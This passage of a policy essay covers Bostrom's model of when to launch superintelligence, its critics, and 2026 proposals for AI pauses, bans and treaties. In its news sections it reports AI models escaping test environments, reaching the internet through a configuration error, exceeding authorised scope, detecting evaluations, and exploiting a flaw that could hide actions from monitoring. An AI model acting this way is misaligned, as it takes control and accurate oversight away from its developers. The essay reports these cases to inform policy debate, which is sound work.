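| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 years |
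| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

These waits match the corresponding entries in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but another entry in its table looks like a mistake. For a starting risk of 95 per cent falling by 1 per cent a year, the table lists 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80 per cent, whereas the paper's formula gives 31.4 years.

Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait. When risk falls by 90 per cent a year, researchers have done most of the useful work within two years. When it falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little. The first year would lower the risk from 50 to 49.5 per cent, raising the chance of success by half a percentage point. But 2.5 per cent of people would die that year, each losing an even chance of a very long life, so the average person's chance of one would fall by about 1.25 points. At 10 per cent a year,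 the first year would add 5 points against the same loss. From a 50 per cent start, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when risk falls by roughly 7.6 per cent a year. If risk falls by less than about 2.3 per cent a year, waiting isn't worthwhile.

In this model, the launch is still dangerous even after a long wait. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, and the launch would then have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing the rest.

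The rule depends only on the current risk, so a planner who redoes the calculation every year arrives at the same date. Real people may keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps thinking "not today".

### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. Bostrom then adds pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. With a yearly discount rate ρ, the launch rule becomes (*m*0 − *m*1)/(*m*0 + ρ + *k*), so a higher discount rate means waiting until the risk is lower.

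Discounting has a large effect when safety progress is slow. At a 3 per cent discount rate, 1,400 expected years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, while 40 years shrink only to 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, down from 35 times as much, and the now-or-never limit drops from 97 to 44 per cent. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

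Discounting has the opposite effect if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. Impatient people then prefer a shorter wait, because delay pushes the better years further off. The next table shows the best wait when risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Discount rate | Later life as good as now | Later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
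| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

This effect has a limit, however good life after launch might be. With a 3 per cent discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, it would still be worth waiting about 3.6 years even if that life were infinitely good. Someone who values that life highly enough mostly wants to survive to have it, and during the wait the falling risk improves the odds of survival faster than ordinary mortality worsens them.

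Most people also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom models this with a standard utility function from economics, in which the value of *x* years of life (discounted and adjusted for quality) is proportional to *x*^0.74. The exponent comes from studies of people's choices about health. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by about 1.67, so someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, because the toss is worth only about 0.84 times what they have now. Adding this caution to the 3 per cent discount rate and the doubled quality of life raises the best wait in the table's example from 6.7 to 8.4 years, when the risk at launch is still about 21 per cent.

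### Before and after the system exists

In the simple model, anyone could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before wide deployment.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can probe it in confinement, change it directly and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months and then at 25 per cent a year for one year. By the end of that year, the risk has fallen by almost half. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years,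 and to 2 per cent a year after that, because researchers have already solved the easier problems.

This favours a short pause late in development. Suppose AGI is five years away, risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work lowers it by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause after that is 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If decision-makers can also speed up Phase 1, they should often do so to reach the windfall sooner.

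In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in 20 years by default, with risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year. If nobody can speed up Phase 1, the best launch comes about 11 months after AGI arrives, at a risk of roughly 10 per cent. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best launch would come 1.3 years from now, at a risk of about 26 per cent. The earlier launch is better in the model despite the higher risk because so many people now alive would otherwise die in the intervening two decades.

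The exact lengths of the pauses depend mostly on the assumed schedule of progress. In its main table of eight scenarios and seven starting risks, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 44 cases in which some pause is best. In 32 of them, to the precision printed, the pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which the rate of progress drops. Under the simple launch rule, while risk falls at 70 per cent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 2 per cent. That threshold rises to 8 per cent when risk falls at 25 per cent a year, and to 32 per cent when it falls at 5 per cent a year. A system with a 25 per cent risk can therefore become worth launching from one week to the next without getting any safer, because another year of research would now reduce the risk by less.

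In another version, decision-makers learn from tests how risky the system is and choose when to deploy it accordingly. Bostrom also doubts that most people could do much to change when AGI becomes possible, because of the competition to build it, but thinks someone might actually be able to decide how long to pause before deployment.

### Who gains from an early launch

A single launch date can't suit everyone, because the best wait depends on how long a person has left to live. In the basic case, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Under the rule, someone with about 10 years left, for whom *m*0 is 0.1, should wait about four months and accept a 48 per cent risk of death at launch. Someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13 per cent.

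Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and should also prefer earlier dates. Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, an approach known as prioritarianism, and he thinks this shortens the best wait further. His argument applies to poor countries even though their populations are younger, because life expectancy there is so much lower that people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

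One objection to this conclusion is that about seventy years make a full life, so an 80-year-old who dies loses much less than a 20-year-old. On that view the young deserve priority, and they have the most to lose from a risky launch. Bostrom replies that years after seventy seem less valuable mainly because they so often bring illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would change. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

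People also care about one another. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, but the grandson might want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### People who do not exist yet

Critics have attacked the model most for leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this choice especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work on the vast number of people who might live in the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that their interests should weigh heavily in what we do now. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper on delayed technology that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström accuses him of building in deniability, so that if anyone calls the conclusions reckless, he can say he was only working out what one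 perspective implies.

Bostrom has more or less said this. In the online discussion he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethics, and that philosophers should be able to examine components one at a time, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal view. This seems a fair defence of the calculations, which follow from assumptions he states openly. It is less convincing as a defence of the paper's conclusion that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", because the paper gives readers who care about future people no reason to accept that conclusion.

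He also pointed out that governments give little weight to people who have not yet been conceived, and spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. That is true, but someone can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether there are any. This distinction accounts for most of the disagreement, because even slight concern for the future can change how long it is best to wait. In the basic case, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would lower the expected remaining life of people now alive from about 910 years to 813, but it would cut the risk of extinction from 19 per cent to 6.

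Another critic's objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as one that is certain to kill a random 19 per cent of people and give everyone else a very long life. Most people would call the second plan monstrous. Yet it leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first plan even worse. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes match by some measure, and that the second plan would treat people very unequally. Both points are reasonable, but in making them Bostrom concedes that expected years of life are not all that matters.

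A model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, shows how much depends on who counts. Binder's aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and reaches a good future. Waiting exposes humanity to a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, *h*, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Launching exposes it once to the risk *p*. The best moment comes when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportional terms, exactly as fast as the background risk is eating away at survival. If *p* falls at rate *k*, this happens when

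*p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

This is Bostrom's launch rule with *m*1 set to zero and human extinction in place of individual death. People die at a rate of about 2.5 per cent a year, but Binder's example puts humanity's yearly extinction risk at only 0.1 per cent. With *p* falling by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable launch risk is about 1 per cent instead of 19 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, that means waiting about 38 years instead of nine. Nearly all the apparent case for hurrying comes from counting individual deaths rather than the survival of the species.

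Binder also noticed that actors who care mainly about their own survival will launch too early from humanity's point of view. For example, a government that puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent will accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent. Publishing a new safety technique might then do harm by making a launch safe enough for that government but not for everyone else. In the model, though, the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9 per cent, so the technique does harm only if something else would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

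The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in a 2024 paper, using a model where the main benefit of AI is economic growth. A planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Houlden's 2024 summary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, how much risk to accept depends mainly on how much growth AI brings, how dangerous it is and how quickly people's gains from extra consumption shrink as they consume more.

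The last of these matters a great deal. If every doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, enough growth can justify almost any gamble. If the gains diminish faster, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and no amount of wealth can make up for a sizeable chance of death. But as Bostrom notes, the planner will accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life are a different kind of gain from a larger income. The benefits in Bostrom's model are mostly extra years, which helps explain why such high risks are acceptable in it. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but doubts that it will stop ageing should be much more cautious than his tables suggest.

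### Consent, guesses and the windfall

Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, much as a patient normally consents before surgery, and he complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many also want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as children who outlive them or a world they can still understand. Overriding those wishes because the calculation favours a launch would be paternalism, which Häggström opposes in this case.

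The consent objection counts against a launch by a single company, but it doesn't settle when a launch should happen. Delay also puts people at risk without their consent, including the person with ten years left, who would do best if the launch came within months. A majority vote would at least give both sides a say, though the losers might still die as a result. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, so he leaves open who should choose the date.

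Bostrom's inputs are also guesses. He rightly advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, because the best wait ranges from nothing to more than a thousand years across his tables. Some of the guesses matter much less than others. If a successful launch brought effectively endless life instead of 1,400 years, the best wait in the basic case would shorten only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. But if it brought only 60 years of life, the best wait would grow to 19.5 years.

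Death is also the worst outcome in the model, but a badly aligned system, or a well-aligned one with a cruel owner, might do worse than kill people. If failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable launch risk would halve to about 9 per cent, and the wait would grow to about 16 years.

Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. He treats this as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. One critic thought such medical progress was the most reasonable alternative to hurrying. But the best wait would be shorter if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous before superintelligence arrived, for instance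 by helping people make biological weapons.

The case for a late pause depends most on the safety windfall, which Bostrom argues for but doesn't measure. Engineers plausibly learn more from a real machine than from a sketch of one, but the windfall requires a system that researchers can study safely and that doesn't hide its aims or abilities. Häggström, in a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both, and thinks that existing systems already show the beginnings of the awareness this would take. Bostrom's model also puts all of AI's risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so studying a powerful system before deployment can also be dangerous. A pause at that stage also requires a developer with a large enough lead. Bostrom thinks that leads are currently a few months, which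 would be long enough for the first part of his windfall but perhaps not the rest.

### The rate and the date

If nobody does any safety work, *k* is zero and the launch rule becomes a risk threshold of (*m*0 − *m*1)/*m*0, the same 97 per cent as in the now-or-never case. The best plan is to launch at once if the risk is below that threshold and never to launch if it is above. Waiting and then launching is never worthwhile, because the risk is the same whenever the launch happens. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about 71 per cent of the people now alive would die during a fifty-year wait.

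If people use the wait to reduce the risk, how fast they work matters more than whether they launch on exactly the best date. In the basic case, where risk falls by 10 per cent a year, launching after either 5 or 15 years reduces expected life by only about 34 years compared with launching at the best time. Doubling the rate of progress to 20 per cent a year would add about 149 years to expected life and cut the best wait to 7.3 years. People who want a later launch and people who want an earlier one therefore have the same reason to fund more safety research.

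Bostrom takes the rate of progress as given, and in his model only medicine and the risk at launch improve during the wait. His formulas leave out courts, regulators and tax systems, though these would affect how good life is afterwards. The model could include them by letting each year of preparation raise the quality of life after launch by some percentage. Even with no risk at launch, waiting would then be worthwhile as long as that percentage was above *m*0 − *m*1, or about 2.4 per cent. Institutions would find that hard to achieve year after year, but the threshold is that high only if people not yet born don't count. If they do, Binder's figure for the yearly risk of extinction would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

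## Bans, thresholds and voluntary slowdowns

Bostrom's launch rule is meant for a single planner deciding when to stop waiting, but several companies and at least two governments are competing, and any of them could go ahead while the others waited. Advocates of restraint want all of them to wait anyway. Their proposals differ in what they limit, who must comply and what ends the limit.

### Forms of restraint

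In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The signatories wanted all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They also wanted governments to step in if the companies didn't act quickly.

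A conditional ban has no set end date. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty that would put every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring and outlaw the publication of research on better methods, and they would bomb a data centre that defied the rules if necessary. Under MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Inspectors would track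 chips and how people use them, and member states would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. People could keep using existing AI.

Some companies have written capability thresholds into their preparedness plans. They promise that once a model can do something dangerous, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon, they will not train or release it further without specified safeguards. A voluntary slowdown is looser, because the company just decides to delay something.

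In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's laboratory, rely on deterrence. They expect a state that fears a rival's superintelligence project to sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to rush for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

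| Form | Who has to comply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length pause | All developers | A date |
| Conditional ban | Everyone under the law or treaty | Stated conditions |
| Treaty on chips and research | Member states, and others under threat of force | Agreement that development has become safe |
| Capability threshold | The company that wrote the policy | Safeguards the company considers adequate |
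| Voluntary slowdown | The company that chose it | The company's own decision |
| Mutual deterrence | Any state that fears sabotage | Nothing specified |

Restraint makes a society readier only if four things are true. Rivals have to be able to agree on it, or at least all be bound by it. Someone has to be able to check that they comply. The time gained has to go into work that lowers the risk. And the restraint has to last until that work is finished, but not for decades afterward.

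### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the promise in the version that took effect on 24 February, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

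OpenAI paused training twice. In August, it halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). By OpenAI's own account, it began its largest planned run on 28 August, and it started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It paused again later that month after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

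OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by 26 November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*), so the public waited a matter of weeks for the company's next flagship.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks this promise has been only partly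 kept, because the companies let evaluators in but give them less access than an employee has, to protect intellectual property.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on stronger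 ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety techniques and people's capabilities improve. They also proposed a series of thresholds that no company should pass without showing that it has adequate safeguards. Neither company had stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

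The US government preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to maintain them, an outside auditor and review by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it.

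Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share testing practices, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The dialogue is the closest the US government has come to the effort that the 1,171 employees requested, but slowing development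 is not among its stated aims.

### Whether rivals can agree

Most of these measures bound only the company that adopted them, and company policies already include exceptions in case rivals don't take similar measures. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points to a clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February change works in much the same way. Such a clause makes sense for each company, since holding back alone might only send customers to a less careful rival. But if every company has one, the least cautious developer sets the standard for all of them.

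If six developers agree to a pause and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it for a year, the chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. Over two years it falls to 28 per cent. In reality, one defection would make others more likely, although the certainty of being blamed for defecting first might deter them all. OpenAI says that it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

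The obvious remedy is a law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." Congress could bind every American developer, and Democrats take control of it in January 2027. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Trump, who would have to sign any such bill, has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

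Even a good American law would not bind China, and supporters of restraint disagree most over this problem. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn so much from them. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that others have already proven, and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still stay ahead.

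The argument works best for modest slowdowns. If the United States halted completely and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, even a 14-month lead would be gone in 14 months. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so he considers an international deal close to essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would resume research only if China proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei apparently believes that a domestic slowdown can achieve much more. Much of their disagreement about China is therefore about how much safety work remains.

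The main attraction of deterrence is that it doesn't require rivals to agree, but each of them must know what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a bid for AI dominance might consist of a few hundred people using a better training method in a data centre that looks like any other. A government that recognised the bid too late couldn't deter it, and a false alarm might start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to clarify the escalation ladder and build data centres away from cities. Those steps would make a strike less deadly but wouldn't make research easier to detect.

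### What inspectors could measure

Rules about hardware are the easiest to verify. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are used for, which is why MIRI's draft limits training operations. The draft's ban on research would be much harder to police.

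Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, and let a qualified agency set the levels. Thresholds target the danger itself and don't become outdated as methods improve. But enforcing them requires judging whether safeguards are good enough, which is harder than counting chips to enforce a cap. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary, secretive judgement calls. Lifland replies that contested judgements look unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The tests are also getting less reliable. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that the company released it even though the testers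 couldn't say whether it was safe.

OpenAI proposes something in between, with thresholds that would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is a single number available early in training, but it is comparable between companies only if they all use the same text, divide it up in the same way, and none of them has trained on it. It also captures little of what a model gains from later training or better tools, so a company could comply with a perplexity threshold and put its effort into those instead.

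Someone then has to do the checking. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported in October on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with access can find important problems, but the public still has to take OpenAI's word about the repairs.

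### How the time gets used

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

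He is probably right about the experiments, but alignment research was not the only work needed in 2023. Governments could have started setting up testing bodies and drafting laws for frontier developers without a more capable model to study. If he is right that safety research needs dangerous models, a pause would be hardest to maintain when it is most useful.

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, partly because it could come at the wrong time. Under the rates of progress he assumes, a pause of about 16 months before AGI exists would reduce the risk by only about 6 per cent, while a pause of the same length just after AGI arrives would reduce it by 48 per cent. If voters and governments will tolerate only one pause, pausing early does harm because it rules out the more effective later pause. But people may also get better at pausing with practice, which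 is partly why Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait.

He is much less impressed by the six-week delay. His group's model suggests it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the January run will begin with better methods than a November run would have had. Amodei accepts that this research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

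Delaying capabilities was not the main purpose, though. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, will move more than 100 more employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These figures come from the company, and the number of problems fixed is a poor guide to how many serious ones remain. But this kind of work lowers risk, which a delay alone would not guarantee.

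The waiting period affects the pace more directly. If AI systems become so good at research that each model can produce its successor almost at once, a mandatory wait would set a minimum time between generations. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would allow four to six. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid much of the delay.

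### Overhang

If a halt covers only large training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use at full scale. If methods improve threefold a year, in line with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, then after a two-year halt a training run of the old size would achieve as much as one nine times larger using the old methods. If the computing power available for the largest run also doubled each year, the total jump would be 36-fold (9 × 4). The table includes a slower rate because methods may improve more slowly when nobody can test them in large runs.

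| Length of halt | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Methods improve threefold a year | Threefold, and computing power doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 243 | 7,776 |

In this simple model, overhang can cancel the delay from a pause, but it can't leave capability higher than it would have been without one. Without the halt, methods and computing power would have grown at least as much over the same two years, and developers would have used them all along. Opponents of a pause often cite overhang as a reason not to have one. Its main harm is that capability rises in one step, so society gets no practice with the models in between.

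States could reduce the jump in capability that would follow if a pause ended overnight on a fixed date. They could ban research on methods as well, as MIRI's draft does, though that is the hardest part to verify. They could cut the ceiling on training runs to a third of its previous level each year, which would hold capability roughly steady. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would then fall to about 10^23 after two years, and many more organisations would need inspection. Or they could end the pause gradually. After two years, regulators might first allow runs a ninth of the old size, which should produce models about as capable as the old ones, and then raise the limit in steps, with tests at each.

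### Ending it, and who decides

OpenAI alone decided when its September pause would start, what conditions would end it and when to tell the public. Eleven days may have been long enough to fix the flaws it found. But every extra day hurt the company's business, so it was poorly placed to judge whether the work was finished.

A ban by law or treaty is more likely to last too long. Officials who lift it too early may be blamed for a catastrophe, but nobody can identify the patients who die because it delayed a cure. Bostrom said in a 2023 interview with UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. An expiry date does not guarantee that a ban will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They were probably right to, but a temporary restriction can become permanent in this way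 once people have organised themselves around it. Advocates of a ban can reply that it is more likely to collapse too early, because so much money and military advantage are at stake.

Enforcement also concentrates power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He adds that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would protect the companies that helped write them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety to build an anti-competitive "moat". Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier companies, so smaller ones avoid the paperwork until they become serious competitors.

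A body that could decide who may train an advanced model anywhere in the world would be more powerful than any existing regulator, and it might exempt its own members. States could limit its power by having separate bodies carry out inspections, grant permits and hear appeals. They could also leave everyone free to use existing models, as MIRI proposes. But a race may also concentrate power, perhaps far more, if one company or government reaches superintelligence first. The objection about concentrated power is therefore strongest against a permanent authority with wide discretion, and weaker against a narrow limit on the largest training runs.

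### Three moratoria in biology

Biologists have held back their own research several times. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, a change they could pass on to their children. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019, Berg was among 18 researchers who called for a worldwide moratorium on such heritable editing.

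| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could defect | Any of the few laboratories with the technique | Foreign and privately funded laboratories | Any skilled team with access to embryos |
| What ended the restraint | A conference agreed on safety rules | The government adopted a review procedure | Nothing yet |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | 38 months | 8 years so far |

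The gain-of-function pause worked because one funder controlled the money. It stopped 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health exempted ten of them. The review procedure that replaced it in 2017 covered only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind, which suggests that ending a pause doesn't settle the argument about risk. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so governments can't pause it by cutting off funding. Restricting the supply of advanced chips is the nearest equivalent, and a good one as long as so few companies can make them.

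Restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted longest, although no global moratorium exists. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it. But this restraint had three advantages that AI lacks: few people badly want the procedure, no country would fall behind its rivals by forgoing it, and He Jiankui's use of it came to light because he announced it.

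An international summit in 2015 declared that clinical use of embryo editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad societal consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions, and eleven years after the summit nobody has met them for embryo editing. A ban on superintelligence with such conditions would probably last a long time.

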